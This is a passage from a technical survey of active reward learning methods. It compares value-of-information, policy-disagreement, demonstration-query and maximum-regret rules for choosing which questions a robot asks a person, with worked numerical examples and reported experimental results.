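It rises with the spread $s$ and falls as the gap $|m|$ between the two policies widens. Entropy and variance depend only on $s$.

Suppose a robot already knows the return of route A. It expects route B to earn the same as A, with a standard deviation of 1. It expects route C to earn 10 less than A, with a standard deviation of 2. The beliefs about B and C are independent, and one question about either route would reveal that route's exact return.

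| | Gap to route A, $m$ | Standard deviation, $s$ | Variance | Value of learning the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Route C | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.0000001 |

C would have to beat its estimate by five standard deviations to match A, which has a probability of about three in ten million. The choice between A and C is therefore settled, but a rule based only on variance would still select a query about C, while a rule based on expected improvement would select one about B.

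Real answers leave some uncertainty. With Gaussian beliefs and the linear queries of the previous section, the same formula holds with $\tilde s$ in place of $s$, where $\tilde s^2$ is the amount by which the answer reduces the variance of the difference. In the food gridworld, where $m = 0$, comparing apple with corn reduces the variance from 2 to 0.22 and raises the expected return by 0.53. Rating the apple raises it by 0.36, and rating the cherry does not raise it at all.

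For a fixed pair of policies, the value always rises with $\tilde s$, so the question with the highest value also leaves the least variance. The information-directed rule selects the same question. Under these assumptions, the two rules differ only in which policies they compare.

Information-directed reward learning relies on Thompson sampling to keep policies that are very unlikely to be optimal, such as route C, off its candidate list. Five fresh draws would include C less than once in 700,000 rounds. With only A and B on the list, the agent asks about B. But if the agent drew C early on, when C seemed more likely to be optimal, and hasn't redrawn the list since, the pair with the largest variance still includes C.

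Lindner and colleagues tested an agent on a task where a simulated swimming robot had to stop at a goal. After 20 queries, regret was 2.4 when the agent refreshed its candidate policies for every query and 7.6 when it drew them only once, at the start. The difference may arise because a fixed list keeps policies that have already been beaten, or because it never includes some good ones.

Refreshing also does little about policies that are only moderately behind. Suppose C's expected return is 2 below A's instead of 10, with the same standard deviation of 2. C now has about a 12% chance of being the best route, so it appears among five draws in roughly half the rounds. Whenever it does, the information-directed rule selects the question about C, which is worth 0.17, over the question about B, which is worth 0.40.

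### Good options to offer are good options to ask about

Calculating the value of information directly takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to update its beliefs and find the best policy again for each possible answer to each possible question. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) presents a shortcut for one type of question, developed for systems that recommend products.

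A choice query asks a person to pick their favourite of $k$ options. A recommendation set also offers $k$ options, but the person gets to keep the one they pick. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, if people answer without error, the best recommendation set is also a choice query with the highest value of information, so the system doesn't have to choose between recommending well and learning what is most useful.

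The proof is short. Let $f(x)$ be the unknown value of option $x$ to the person. For a set $X = (x_1, \dots, x_k)$, let $V(X)$ be the expected value of the system's final recommendation after the person has chosen from $X$, and let

$$U(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{f(x_1), \dots, f(x_k)\}\big]$$

be the expected value of the favourite itself. After hearing the answer, the system can always recommend the option the person has just picked, so $V(X) \geq U(X)$. Now suppose the system would recommend $x_1^+$ if the person picked the first option, $x_2^+$ if the second, and so on. Collect these recommendations in a new set $X^+$. A person who chooses freely from $X^+$ does at least as well as one to whom the system assigns an item from it. Together,

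$$U(X) \leq V(X) \leq U(X^+).$$

So no set can have a $V$ above the largest $U$, and the set with the largest $U$ reaches that limit. The system can maximize $U$ without planning for each possible answer.

Adding an option to a set raises $U$ by no more than adding it to any subset of that set. Because of this property, called submodularity, a system can build a set one item at a time and be guaranteed to come close to the best set. The longer journal version, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020), also describes a local search that has no such guarantee but found near-optimal sets much faster in practice.

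In the three-route example, A and B are the best pair to offer, so "A or B?" is the best pairwise question. Its value is 0.40, the same as learning B's return exactly, because the decision depends only on which route is better.

Besides error-free answers, the exact theorem assumes that each question is chosen as if it were the last and that the system can ask about anything it could finally recommend. The second condition restricts the theorem's use in reward learning. The theorem covers comparisons of complete policies and, in a deterministic environment, of complete trajectories. Where outcomes are random, one trajectory is only a sample of what its policy does. The theorem doesn't cover ratings of states or comparisons of short clips, because an agent can't deploy an apple or a two-second clip of driving.

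### From products to policies

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. They had swarms of robots in mind, where an expert can recognize good behaviour of the whole swarm but can't write a reward function for the individual robot. In each round the robot demonstrates a new policy, and the expert says whether it is better than the best demonstration so far. APRIL describes a trajectory by a vector $\mathbf{u}$ that lists the fraction of time spent in each of several kinds of situation, and it assumes that the expert's opinion of the trajectory is a weighted sum $\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u} \rangle$. The score of a new trajectory is then

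$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[\max\big(\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u} \rangle, \langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u}_{\text{best}} \rangle\big)\big],$$

averaged over all weights that agree with the expert's earlier answers. This is $U(X)$ for a set of two options, one of which is always the current best.

Fixing the current best policy as one of the two options simplifies the search but can exclude the best question. Suppose the current best has a known return of 0, and two untried policies have independent returns with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Comparing either untried policy with the current best gives an expected improvement of 0.40, while comparing the untried policies with each other gives 0.56.

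Averaging over all consistent weight vectors is intractable when the weights have many dimensions, so Akrour and colleagues made two approximations. For each of the two possible answers, they replaced the average over the remaining weight vectors with a single representative vector, found by a support vector machine (a standard method for learning to classify or rank). They estimated the probability of each answer from how well that vector separates better demonstrations from worse ones. The score is fast to compute, but they acknowledge that the optimality guarantees no longer apply.

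APRIL was tested on driving an underpowered car up a mountain and on choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, with a program playing the expert. In both tasks it needed about 15 demonstrations to match inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour and had an expert trajectory from the start. These results show that a couple of dozen one-bit answers can be enough to match that method, but not how much the choice of questions contributed, because neither task included a version of APRIL with random questions. Random selection was a baseline only in a separate artificial ranking problem, where it caught up with APRIL as the number of dimensions grew from 10 to 100.

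In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) study the same score without fixing one of the options. The name stands for the expected utility of the best option, where $q$ is the number of options in a query. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) introduced the version for pairs in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*. The goal is to find a good design, such as an animation that looks like fire, when a person can say which of several designs is best but can't grade them.

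For a pair of options with Gaussian beliefs, qEUBO is the sum of two familiar quantities. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the expected values, $m = \mu_1 - \mu_2$, and $s$ for the standard deviation of the difference,

$$U(x_1, x_2) = \max(\mu_1, \mu_2) + s\,\varphi(m/s) - |m|\,\Phi(-|m|/s).$$

Under expected improvement, a pair scores well if its better member looks good and there is real doubt about which member is better. The variance rule has no term for how good the better member looks, and it ignores the gap $m$ when measuring the doubt.

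Astudillo and colleagues prove a weaker result for people who sometimes answer incorrectly. If errors follow the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, asking about the pair that maximizes qEUBO leads to an expected final value at most $0.28\lambda$ below what the best question would achieve with error-free answers. With four options, the bound is $0.60\lambda$. These guarantees can be weak in practice. At $\lambda = 1$, people choose an option that is better by one unit 73% of the time, and the possible loss of 0.28 is most of the 0.40 that an error-free answer adds in the three-route example.

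Astudillo and colleagues also found a serious fault in qEI, a version of expected improvement for comparisons. qEI takes the highest expected value among the options shown so far and scores a query by how far the best option in it is expected to exceed that value. If the current best option has a known value, including it in a query can't produce an improvement, so qEI leaves it out. The person then compares other options only with each other and never reveals whether any of them beats the current best. Astudillo and colleagues construct a case where the regret of qEI stays above a fixed positive level no matter how many questions the person answers. The regret of qEUBO shrinks faster than $1/n$ as the number of questions $n$ grows, although the proof requires a finite set of options, pairwise queries and some technical conditions.

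When each query offered two options, qEUBO had the lowest regret of the tested rules on five of six simulated design problems with four to seven variables. One of the rules it outperformed maximized information about which option is best, the criterion that Lindner and colleagues rejected for policies. That rule took 13 to 25 seconds to choose a query, while qEUBO took 7 to 12. These problems involve no planning, since the person compares the designs directly. The results support the value criterion but don't show how it would perform if every option were a policy that the agent first had to train.

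### Two useful questions, each worth nothing

All of these rules score a question as if it were the last, and this can make a useful question look worthless. Suppose a safe route has a known return of 1.6. A second route collects a pear and a plum, each independently worth 0 or 1 to the person with equal probability. The second route's expected return is 1, so the robot would take the safe route.

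If the robot asks about the pear and hears "1", the second route's expected return rises to 1.5, which is still below 1.6. If it hears "0", that return falls. Neither answer changes the decision, so the question has zero value, and the same holds for the plum. But if the robot asks both questions, there is a one-in-four chance that both fruits are worth 1. The second route then returns 2, a gain of 0.4. Together the two questions have an expected value of 0.1, yet a robot that stops when no single question has positive value will never ask either.

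The variance rule does better here because it doesn't depend on the mean. Rating the pear removes half the variance of the difference between the routes, so the robot asks about the pear as long as the second route is on its candidate list. Five Thompson sampling draws include both routes about 76% of the time.

Comparing the complete routes would also solve the problem, because one error-free answer to "safe route or fruit route?" is worth the full 0.1. But the problem can return if the person makes errors. Suppose one policy has a 90% chance of being better, the same amount is at stake either way, and the person answers correctly 70% of the time. An answer favoring the other policy lowers the 90% only to 79%, so the agent would still choose the same policy. It would take three such answers in a row to make it switch.

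With Gaussian beliefs, a relevant question always has some value, but that value can be misleadingly small. If the gap between two policies is 2 and each of two questions reduces the variance of the difference by 0.5, the first question alone is worth 0.0005, while the two together are worth 0.0085, about 17 times as much. A rule that stops when the next question isn't worth asking on its own can therefore stop too soon. The agent could plan several questions ahead, but it would have to consider every follow-up question after every possible answer, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps.

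### Value of information in the worst case

Calculating an expected value requires a probability for each reward function. An agent without these probabilities can still keep track of which reward functions fit the answers so far and plan for the worst case among them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use this approach to score feedback by how well it serves a stated purpose. For each decision the agent could make, they find the largest loss under any of the remaining reward functions. They call the smallest of these losses the uninformativeness of the feedback.

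Whether this is a counterpart to the value of information depends on the purpose. Lazzati and Metelli develop their algorithm to estimate the difference in return between two policies. If the remaining reward functions put that difference between $a$ and $b$, the best estimate is the midpoint and the uninformativeness is $(b - a)/2$. In their simulation the range runs from −0.62 to 1.02, so the agent estimates 0.20 and could be wrong by up to 0.82. This is a worst-case version of the variance rule, and it also ignores whether the better policy is already known. A difference known to lie between 8 and 12 has an uninformativeness of 2, although the better policy is clear, while a difference between −1 and 1, which leaves the better policy unknown, has only 1.

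Their framework also allows planning as the purpose, with regret as the loss. Suppose the agent has to choose one of the two policies. The range from 8 to 12 scores 0, because one policy is better under every remaining reward function. The range from −1 to 1 scores 1. These scores are the agent's worst-case regret, so they measure how bad its choice could be.

This measure applies to feedback the agent already has, so choosing the next question takes one more step. Viappiani and Boutilier add that step in the worst-case half of their 2020 paper, where they judge a question by the regret that could remain after its least helpful answer. They prove that here too the best set to recommend is also a best set to ask about. Because this approach doesn't use probabilities, a far-fetched reward function counts as much as a likely one until an answer rules it out.

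## When is disagreement between policies a good guide to what to ask?

Policy-disagreement rules select questions on which plausible policies behave differently, or whose answers would change the agent's own behaviour. Unlike value-of-information rules, they don't measure how much the return would change. Disagreement is a good guide to the extent that bigger changes in behaviour also bring bigger changes in return.

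### Asking where two plausible policies part ways

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, studied a learner that shows an expert two short clips of behaviour from the same starting state and asks which is closer to the behaviour they want. The learner has a posterior distribution over policies and no reward model. Each policy is described by a parameter vector $\theta$, and one of them is the expert's target $\theta^*$.

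Let $d(\xi, \theta)$ be the average distance between a clip $\xi$ and the clips that policy $\theta$ would produce from the same start, adding up the differences in states and actions step by step. The model of the expert is

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \mid \theta^*) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(\xi_2, \theta^*) - d(\xi_1, \theta^*)}{\sigma_r}\right),$$

so the expert usually prefers the clip nearer to the target and makes more mistakes when both are about equally near.

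In query by disagreement, the learner draws a starting state, then two policies from the posterior, and estimates how far apart their clips would be. It asks the expert only if the distance is large enough. Wilson and colleagues set the threshold roughly so that an expert whose target was one of the two policies would pick that policy's clip 95% of the time. If the distance is too small, the learner tries another state and another pair. After too many failed attempts, it uses the pair with the largest estimated distance. The expert therefore mostly sees clips that are easy to tell apart.

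Their other rule, expected belief change, generates a list of such questions and picks the one whose answer should shift the posterior furthest:

$$\sum_y P(y \mid q, \mathcal{D}) \int \big| P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) - P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D} \cup \{(q, y)\}) \big| \, d\theta.$$

For a question with two possible answers, this simplifies to $2\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big|P(y{=}1 \mid q, \theta) - P(y{=}1 \mid q, \mathcal{D})\big|$. The score is high when the plausible targets confidently predict different answers, and zero when they all assign the same probability to each answer, even if that probability is one half.

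Wilson and colleagues tested both rules on four simulated control tasks, with a program as the expert. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to escape a valley, it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 chosen by expected belief change. The advantage was also large when the task was balancing a pole on a cart. In both tasks, many different policies behave almost identically, so the behaviors in a random pair were often too similar for the expert to judge between them.

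The advantage nearly disappeared in the other two tasks. A two-link robot learned to swing up into a handstand from only 25 answers to random questions, which left little room for improvement. In the bicycle task, all clips began close to balance, where good and bad riding are easy to tell apart. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement on every task except the bicycle, but took about ten times as long to compute.

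The random baseline drew its policies from the prior, so it did not use any earlier answers. Some of the advantage in Mountain Car may therefore come from drawing policies from the posterior rather than from checking for disagreement. A baseline that drew from the posterior without checking for disagreement would have separated the two effects.

### How far would one more rating move the policy?

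A robot can also ask for ratings of its own attempts. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) had a robot hand learn to grasp a box this way. They used a Gaussian process to predict the expert's rating from the forces at the fingertips, and chose which attempts to show the expert using standard rules from Bayesian optimization. Of these rules, probability of improvement needed the fewest ratings. It scores an attempt by the chance that its reward beats the best so far.

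Such rules look for high rewards and take no account of what the policy would do with the answer. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, therefore introduced expected policy divergence. The agent first updates its current policy $\pi$ with the reward model it already has, which gives a baseline $\tilde\pi$. It then imagines a rating $y$ for attempt $o$, adds it to the data and refits the reward model. Finally, it goes back to $\pi$ and repeats the policy update with the refitted model, which gives $\pi_{o,y}$. Because both updates start from the same policy, any difference between the results comes from the imagined rating. The score is the average difference,

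$$\mathrm{EPD}(o) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{o,y} \,\|\, \tilde\pi\big)\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(x) \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, dx.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If no attempt scores above a threshold $\kappa$, the robot asks nothing.

Each imagined rating requires refitting and replanning, so Daniel and colleagues considered only one or two per attempt. An optimistic version imagines a rating one standard deviation above the prediction, a pessimistic version imagines one standard deviation below, and a third version averages over both. Imagining exactly the predicted rating would not help, because it would leave the average reward estimate, and therefore the policy, unchanged. In a simulated reaching task, the optimistic version needed more ratings than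 either of the others to reach the same performance.

With thresholds set so that both rules performed about equally well on the reaching task, expected policy divergence needed fewer ratings than probability of improvement. It stopped requesting ratings after around 400 attempts, when the policy had converged, while probability of improvement continued to request them. In a simulated task of swinging up a pendulum, expected policy divergence performed slightly better with less than half as many ratings. A real robot then learned the swing-up in all three trials, with about eight ratings per trial. The experiments did not include random questions or a parameter-information rule, so they show an advantage only over a rule that looks for high rewards.

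The divergence also depends on how widely the policy spreads its choices, which is unrelated to return. Suppose the policy draws one setting of the robot's controller from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a rating moves the mean by $\Delta$ and leaves $\sigma$ unchanged, the divergence is $\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2$. A shift of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.005 when $\sigma = 1$ and 0.5 when $\sigma = 0.1$, regardless of its effect on return. This makes it hard to choose a threshold in advance. Daniel and colleagues used thresholds of 0.02 for reaching, 0.001 for the simulated pendulum and 0.005 for the real one.

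### Ten small changes or one large one

Suppose a robot carries a parcel along a corridor of ten cells and can drive through each cell with its light on or off. The person prefers the same light setting in every cell, by 0.001 per cell. At the end of the corridor the robot hands the parcel to one of two desks, and the right desk is worth 3 more than the wrong one. The robot has no idea which light setting or desk the person prefers. It can ask one question, which the person will answer without error.

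| Question | Actions that could change | Possible gain in return | Expected belief change | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on or off? | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Which desk? | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

Counting changed actions favours the light by ten to one, although the desk is worth 300 times as much. Kullback-Leibler divergence can have the same problem. If the policy takes its preferred action 99% of the time in every state, each reversed preference adds 4.5 nats, so the light scores 45 nats and the desk 4.5. Query by disagreement would also measure a larger difference between clips that differ in the light if it weighted every differing action equally.

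Both questions score equally on expected belief change, because each answer eliminates half of the plausible policies. Lindner and colleagues raised an objection to learning which policy is best, and it applies here too.

Disagreement is more useful for discarding questions than for ranking them. If every plausible policy behaves the same way whatever the answer, the agent can skip the question. To rank the rest, it needs to know how much return each change in its behavior would bring. Disagreement alone ranks questions well only if every wrong action reduces return by about the same amount, or if the person wants the agent to imitate a target, as in Wilson and colleagues' experiments.

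A rule that considers only one answer at a time can discard useful questions. In the earlier example of a safe route and a route with a pear and a plum, learning just one fruit's rating would not change the robot's route. With a planner that returns only the best policy, expected policy divergence would therefore give both rating questions a score of zero. Query by disagreement could still ask about the two complete routes, because both policies are in the posterior.

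### Where should an expert demonstrate?

The same problem arises when the agent asks for demonstrations. Here a query is a starting state, and the expert responds with one action or a whole trajectory. Let $Q^*(s, a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $V^*(s)$ be the highest of these values in state $s$. The usual model of an imperfect expert is

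$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s, a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s, a'))},$$

where a larger $\beta$ again means a more reliable person.

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) proposed asking about the state where the learner is most uncertain about the expert's policy. Each plausible reward function implies a probability that the expert takes a particular action in a given state, so the posterior over rewards yields a distribution over this probability. Their rule computes the entropy of that distribution for each action, averages the entropies across actions, and picks the state with the highest average.

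*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample with $\beta = 2$. In one state, the first action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the second is worth 1. The first action is better either way, but the expert's probability of choosing it has two possible values, so the state scores one bit. In another state, each of two actions is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. There is an 18% chance that one action is better than the other, but this state scores only 0.86 bits, so the rule picks the first state.

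The counterexample depends on how the entropy is calculated. Lopes and colleagues' method sorts probabilities into bins before computing the entropy. The two probabilities in the first state are 0.9997 and 0.999994, so with ten equal bins, both land in the top bin and the state scores zero. The problem can still occur with other values. If the best action is ahead by either 0.3 or 0.9, the probabilities are about 0.65 and 0.86. These fall into different bins, so the state scores above zero even though the best action is known.

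Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a different rule in 2023, for demonstrations of whole trajectories. It adds up the entropy of the expert's predicted action at every step. This entropy has two parts:

$$H(a \mid s, \mathcal{D}) = I(a; Q^* \mid s, \mathcal{D}) + \mathbb{E}\big[H(a \mid s, Q^*)\big].$$

The first part is what the agent would learn about $Q^*$ from seeing the action. The second is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew every reward, and it is large wherever several actions are equally good.

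The PAC paper illustrates this weakness with a gridworld that contains a jail, a cell the agent can never leave. All five actions there are equally good, so the expert picks each with probability 1/5. The entropy is $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, the maximum for five actions, and all of it comes from the second part. A demonstration that starts in jail stays there, so the entropy is at its maximum at every step, but the agent learns nothing from it. The entropy never falls, so the rule requests the same demonstration forever. Lopes and colleagues' rule avoids this problem because the agent knows that each probability is exactly 1/5 and so has no uncertainty about it.

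Brown, Cui and Niekum's 2018 rule does take return into account. For each starting state, it computes a high quantile of the posterior distribution of the current policy's regret, such as the level that regret exceeds with only 5% probability. This quantile is called the value at risk, and the learner requests a demonstration from the state where this value is highest. But high regret from one state can be due to a decision made later.

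Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two actions is better in either of two states. In the first state, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state, where one action earns 10 and the other −10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value at risk is $4 + 0.9 \times 20 = 22$ in the first state and 20 in the second, so the rule asks about the first. (The PAC paper reports average regrets, which are half these values, but the order is the same.) If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, its average regret is 10.5. A demonstration that reveals the better action in the first state reduces this to 9.5, while one in the second state reduces it to 1.

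### Separating one bad decision from the next

PAC-EIG, the paper's own rule, avoids this problem by using immediate regret, which is the loss from a single decision if the agent acts optimally afterwards:

$$R_\pi(s) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi(s)), \qquad G(\pi^*) - G(\pi) = \sum_s f^\pi(s)\, R_\pi(s).$$

The second equation shows that total regret is the sum of the immediate regret in each state, weighted by how often the policy visits that state. In the two-state example, the immediate regret is at most 4 in the first state and 20 in the second. For the parcel robot, it is at most 0.001 in each corridor cell and 3 at the desks.

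Information about total regret would be the wrong target. Suppose the agent's policy takes a safe action worth 0, and two other actions are worth 50 and −100, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Its regret is 50 either way, so there is no uncertainty about regret to reduce, even though the agent is certainly making a mistake. PAC-EIG therefore compares the policy's action with each alternative $a$ separately:

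$$R_\pi(s, a) = \max\{0,\; Q^*(s, a) - Q^*(s, \pi(s))\}.$$

In the example, this is 50 for one of the two actions and 0 for the other, and a demonstration can help show which.

For a tolerated total regret of $\epsilon$, the rule then replaces each of these numbers with one of three labels:

$$E_{s,a} = \begin{cases} \text{correct} & \text{if } R_\pi(s,a) = 0, \\ \text{approximately correct} & \text{if } 0 < R_\pi(s,a) < (1-\gamma)\epsilon, \\ \text{not correct} & \text{if } R_\pi(s,a) \geq (1-\gamma)\epsilon. \end{cases}$$

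The factor $1 - \gamma$ ensures that losses below $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ at every step add up, with discounting, to less than $\epsilon$. The agent picks the starting state $s_0$ that maximizes $I(\tau; E \mid s_0, \mathcal{D})$, the expected information from the demonstration $\tau$ about all the labels together. The paper's other rule, Reward-EIG, is a parameter-information rule that maximizes $I(\tau; r \mid s_0, \mathcal{D})$.

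The labels alone wouldn't solve the parcel robot's problem. With a threshold of 0.01, a wrong light setting is "approximately correct" and a wrong desk is "not correct". But an error-free answer about the light would still separate "correct" from "approximately correct", so it would provide one bit of information, as much as an answer about the desk.

The desk question is more informative than the light question because the expert makes more mistakes when little is at stake. With $\beta = 4$, the expert chooses the better light setting in a given cell only 50.1% of the time, so observing that choice provides about 0.000002 nats. The expert almost always chooses the better desk, so observing that choice provides 0.69 nats. The information levels off once the stakes are high enough, and would still be 0.69 nats if the desks differed in value by 20 instead of 3.

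### What the guarantee requires

A policy is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if its regret is below $\epsilon$ with posterior probability at least $1 - \delta$. The paper proves that as long as no policy meets this standard, for $\delta \leq 1/2$, some state exists where one more demonstration has an expected information gain about the labels of at least

$$\frac{\delta\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}{4\,|\mathcal{A}|^2\,(|\mathcal{A}|-1)^3\,|\mathcal{S}|},$$

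where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

The proof shows that a policy with a regret of $\epsilon$ or more must have an immediate regret of at least $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ in some state. Since there are finitely many states, at least one has a probability of $\delta / |\mathcal{S}|$ or more of being such a state. While choosing questions, the agent uses a policy that takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state, so this action has a probability of at least $1/|\mathcal{A}|$ of being optimal. The expert would act differently if the action were optimal than if it had this much immediate regret, and the middle label separates the two cases enough to make the difference detectable, so a demonstration is informative. The labels initially have finite entropy, and dividing it by the minimum information gain per demonstration gives an upper bound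 on the expected number of demonstrations.

This bound is extremely loose. For a board with 100 states and five actions, with $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, it comes to about nine trillion demonstrations. The paper doesn't claim it is tight. The bound matters in practice because it means PAC-EIG can't get stuck in the jail.

The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions: the state and action spaces are finite, the agent knows the transition probabilities, and the expert's errors follow the model exactly, with a known $\beta$. The probability $1 - \delta$ comes from the agent's own posterior, so it means little if the prior excludes the true reward function.

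### Visiting frequencies made the difference

The paper tested the rules in three kinds of gridworld, with 16 random instances of each. In the jail world, the agent had to learn the penalties for mud, water and lava from full trajectories. Kweon, Hwang and Park's rule requested demonstrations from the jail every time, and the agent learned nothing useful from them. PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG both led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 instances.

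The second world was a 10 × 10 board with a random reward in each cell and only two possible starting cells, which meant that much of the board hardly mattered. Each query was for a single action. Plain PAC-EIG performed about as well as Reward-EIG and the value-at-risk rule. A version of PAC-EIG that multiplies each immediate regret by the policy's visitation frequency before assigning the labels did much better than all three. By the 50th query, its true regret was zero and its policy was PAC for $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$.

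The rule therefore outperformed learning the reward only when it accounted for how often the agent would face each decision, as well as which actions might be wrong.

In the third world, an 8 × 8 board, the agent was equally likely to start in any cell. PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG performed about equally well in regret and in how much they learned about the reward. This makes sense because the agent needs a good decision in every cell, so few rewards are safe to ignore. The value-at-risk rule roughly matched both. The paper calls that rule a strong option despite its own counterexample.

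## How does maximum-regret selection work for robots?

Maximum-regret rules also take into account how bad a wrong decision would be, but they compare complete paths instead of single actions. They select two paths that are each poor under the reward function that favours the other. The method developed from the older ideas of judging a policy by its worst-case regret and grouping reward functions by the path that is best under them.

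### Guarding against the worst remaining reward

Like the worst-case methods described earlier, Regan and Boutilier's procedure uses no probabilities, only the set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that fit the answers so far. The maximum regret of a policy with visitation frequencies $\mathbf{f}$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(\mathbf{f}, \mathcal{R}) = \max_{\mathbf{r} \in \mathcal{R}} \max_{\mathbf{g}} \langle \mathbf{g} - \mathbf{f}, \mathbf{r} \rangle,$$

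where $\mathbf{g}$ ranges over the visitation frequencies of all policies. This resembles a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary then picks the reward function and rival policy that make it look worst. The agent chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, called the minimax-regret policy. If that regret is $\delta$, no other policy can be better by more than $\delta$ under any remaining reward function, so the agent knows when it can safely stop asking.

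Maximin, a more common cautious criterion, chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return. Reward functions under which every policy does badly can dominate that choice, even though the agent can't avoid a low return under them. Regret counts a low return against a policy only if another policy would have earned more.

Each question in the procedure has the form "Is $r(s, a)$ at least $b$?", with $b$ halfway along the range still possible for that reward, so either answer halves the range. To decide which reward to ask about, the agent multiplies the width of each range, $\Delta(s, a)$, by how often a policy takes that action in that state. It does this for both the minimax-regret policy $\mathbf{f}$ and the adversary's policy $\mathbf{g}$, and selects

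$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{s, a} \max\{f(s, a)\,\Delta(s, a),\; g(s, a)\,\Delta(s, a)\}.$$

Regan and Boutilier tested this rule on 20 random tasks with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, it found a nearly optimal policy within 50 questions and a provably optimal one within 100. It chose up to eight questions about a few influential rewards and none about most of the others. A simpler rule that always halved the widest range left 15.6% of the uncertainty about rewards, compared with 67.8%, but reduced regret more slowly.

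A weakness of the formula is that it considers the two policies separately. In the food gridworld, the cherry is on both routes, so its reward cancels out of $\langle \mathbf{g} - \mathbf{f}, \mathbf{r} \rangle$, but it would still score highly if its range were wide. Weighting each range by $|f(s, a) - g(s, a)|$ would prevent this. The procedure also assumes that people answer without error, and computing maximum regret exactly is practical only for small tasks.

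### Many weights, one path

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, considered robots that share an industrial site with people. An operator marks areas to avoid, one-way roads and speed limits on a map, but doesn't say how much each of them matters. The cost of a path $P$ is

$$c(P) = \boldsymbol\phi(P) \cdot \mathbf{w} + t(P),$$

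where $\boldsymbol\phi(P)$ measures how far the path violates each constraint, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the unknown penalties in seconds, and $t(P)$ is the travel time. An equivalence region is the set of all weight vectors that have the same best path.

Suppose crossing a restricted area saves 20 seconds but carries a penalty somewhere between 0 and 100 seconds. The robot should cross if the penalty is below 20 and take the detour if it is above 20. The range therefore contains only two equivalence regions, and an error-free answer to "cross or detour?" is enough to choose between them.

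*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes an established alternative called volume removal, in which the robot picks the question whose less informative answer still rules out the most weight vectors. If some other question could reveal whether the penalty is above 50 seconds, the robot would ask it, because either answer rules out half the range. But if the answer is "below 50", the robot still doesn't know whether to cross.

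Wilde and colleagues instead keep a probability for each region. After each answer, they multiply a region's probability by the person's assumed accuracy $p$ if every weight vector in the region agrees with the answer, by $1 - p$ if none does, and by one half if only some do. The robot asks the question that should remove the most total probability from the regions, measured before rescaling.

In 180 trials, a program answered questions about sites on which real users had marked 26 to 52 constraints. Maximum-regret selection converged on the right region within 30 questions in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for volume removal. When the program gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, these figures fell to 42% and 20%.

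Equivalence regions show which path is best but not by how much. In the example, crossing is one second worse for the operator than the detour if the penalty is 21 seconds, and 80 seconds worse if the penalty is 100 seconds. The regions also become less useful when paths can vary continuously, because almost every weight vector may then have its own slightly different best path. Ellis and colleagues generalize the idea by letting the designer define equivalence differently, for example by grouping reward functions that rank all behaviours in the same order.

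### How the rule chooses a pair of paths

In their 2020 paper, Wilde and colleagues keep the probabilities and add the size of the possible loss. The robot draws a set of weight vectors at random (200 in their driving simulations) and uses its planner to find the best path for each. It then considers the vectors in pairs. Let $\mathbf{w}_P$ and $\mathbf{w}_Q$ be two of them, with best paths $P$ and $Q$, and let $G_P$ and $G_Q$ be the returns under these weights. The 2020 paper measures regret as a ratio, so the regret of using $P$ when $\mathbf{w}_Q$ is true is

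$$\rho(P \mid \mathbf{w}_Q) = 1 - \frac{G_Q(P)}{G_Q(Q)}.$$

The robot adds the regret in the other direction and multiplies the sum by both posterior probabilities:

$$P(\mathbf{w}_P \mid \mathcal{D})\; P(\mathbf{w}_Q \mid \mathcal{D})\, \big[\rho(P \mid \mathbf{w}_Q) + \rho(Q \mid \mathbf{w}_P)\big].$$

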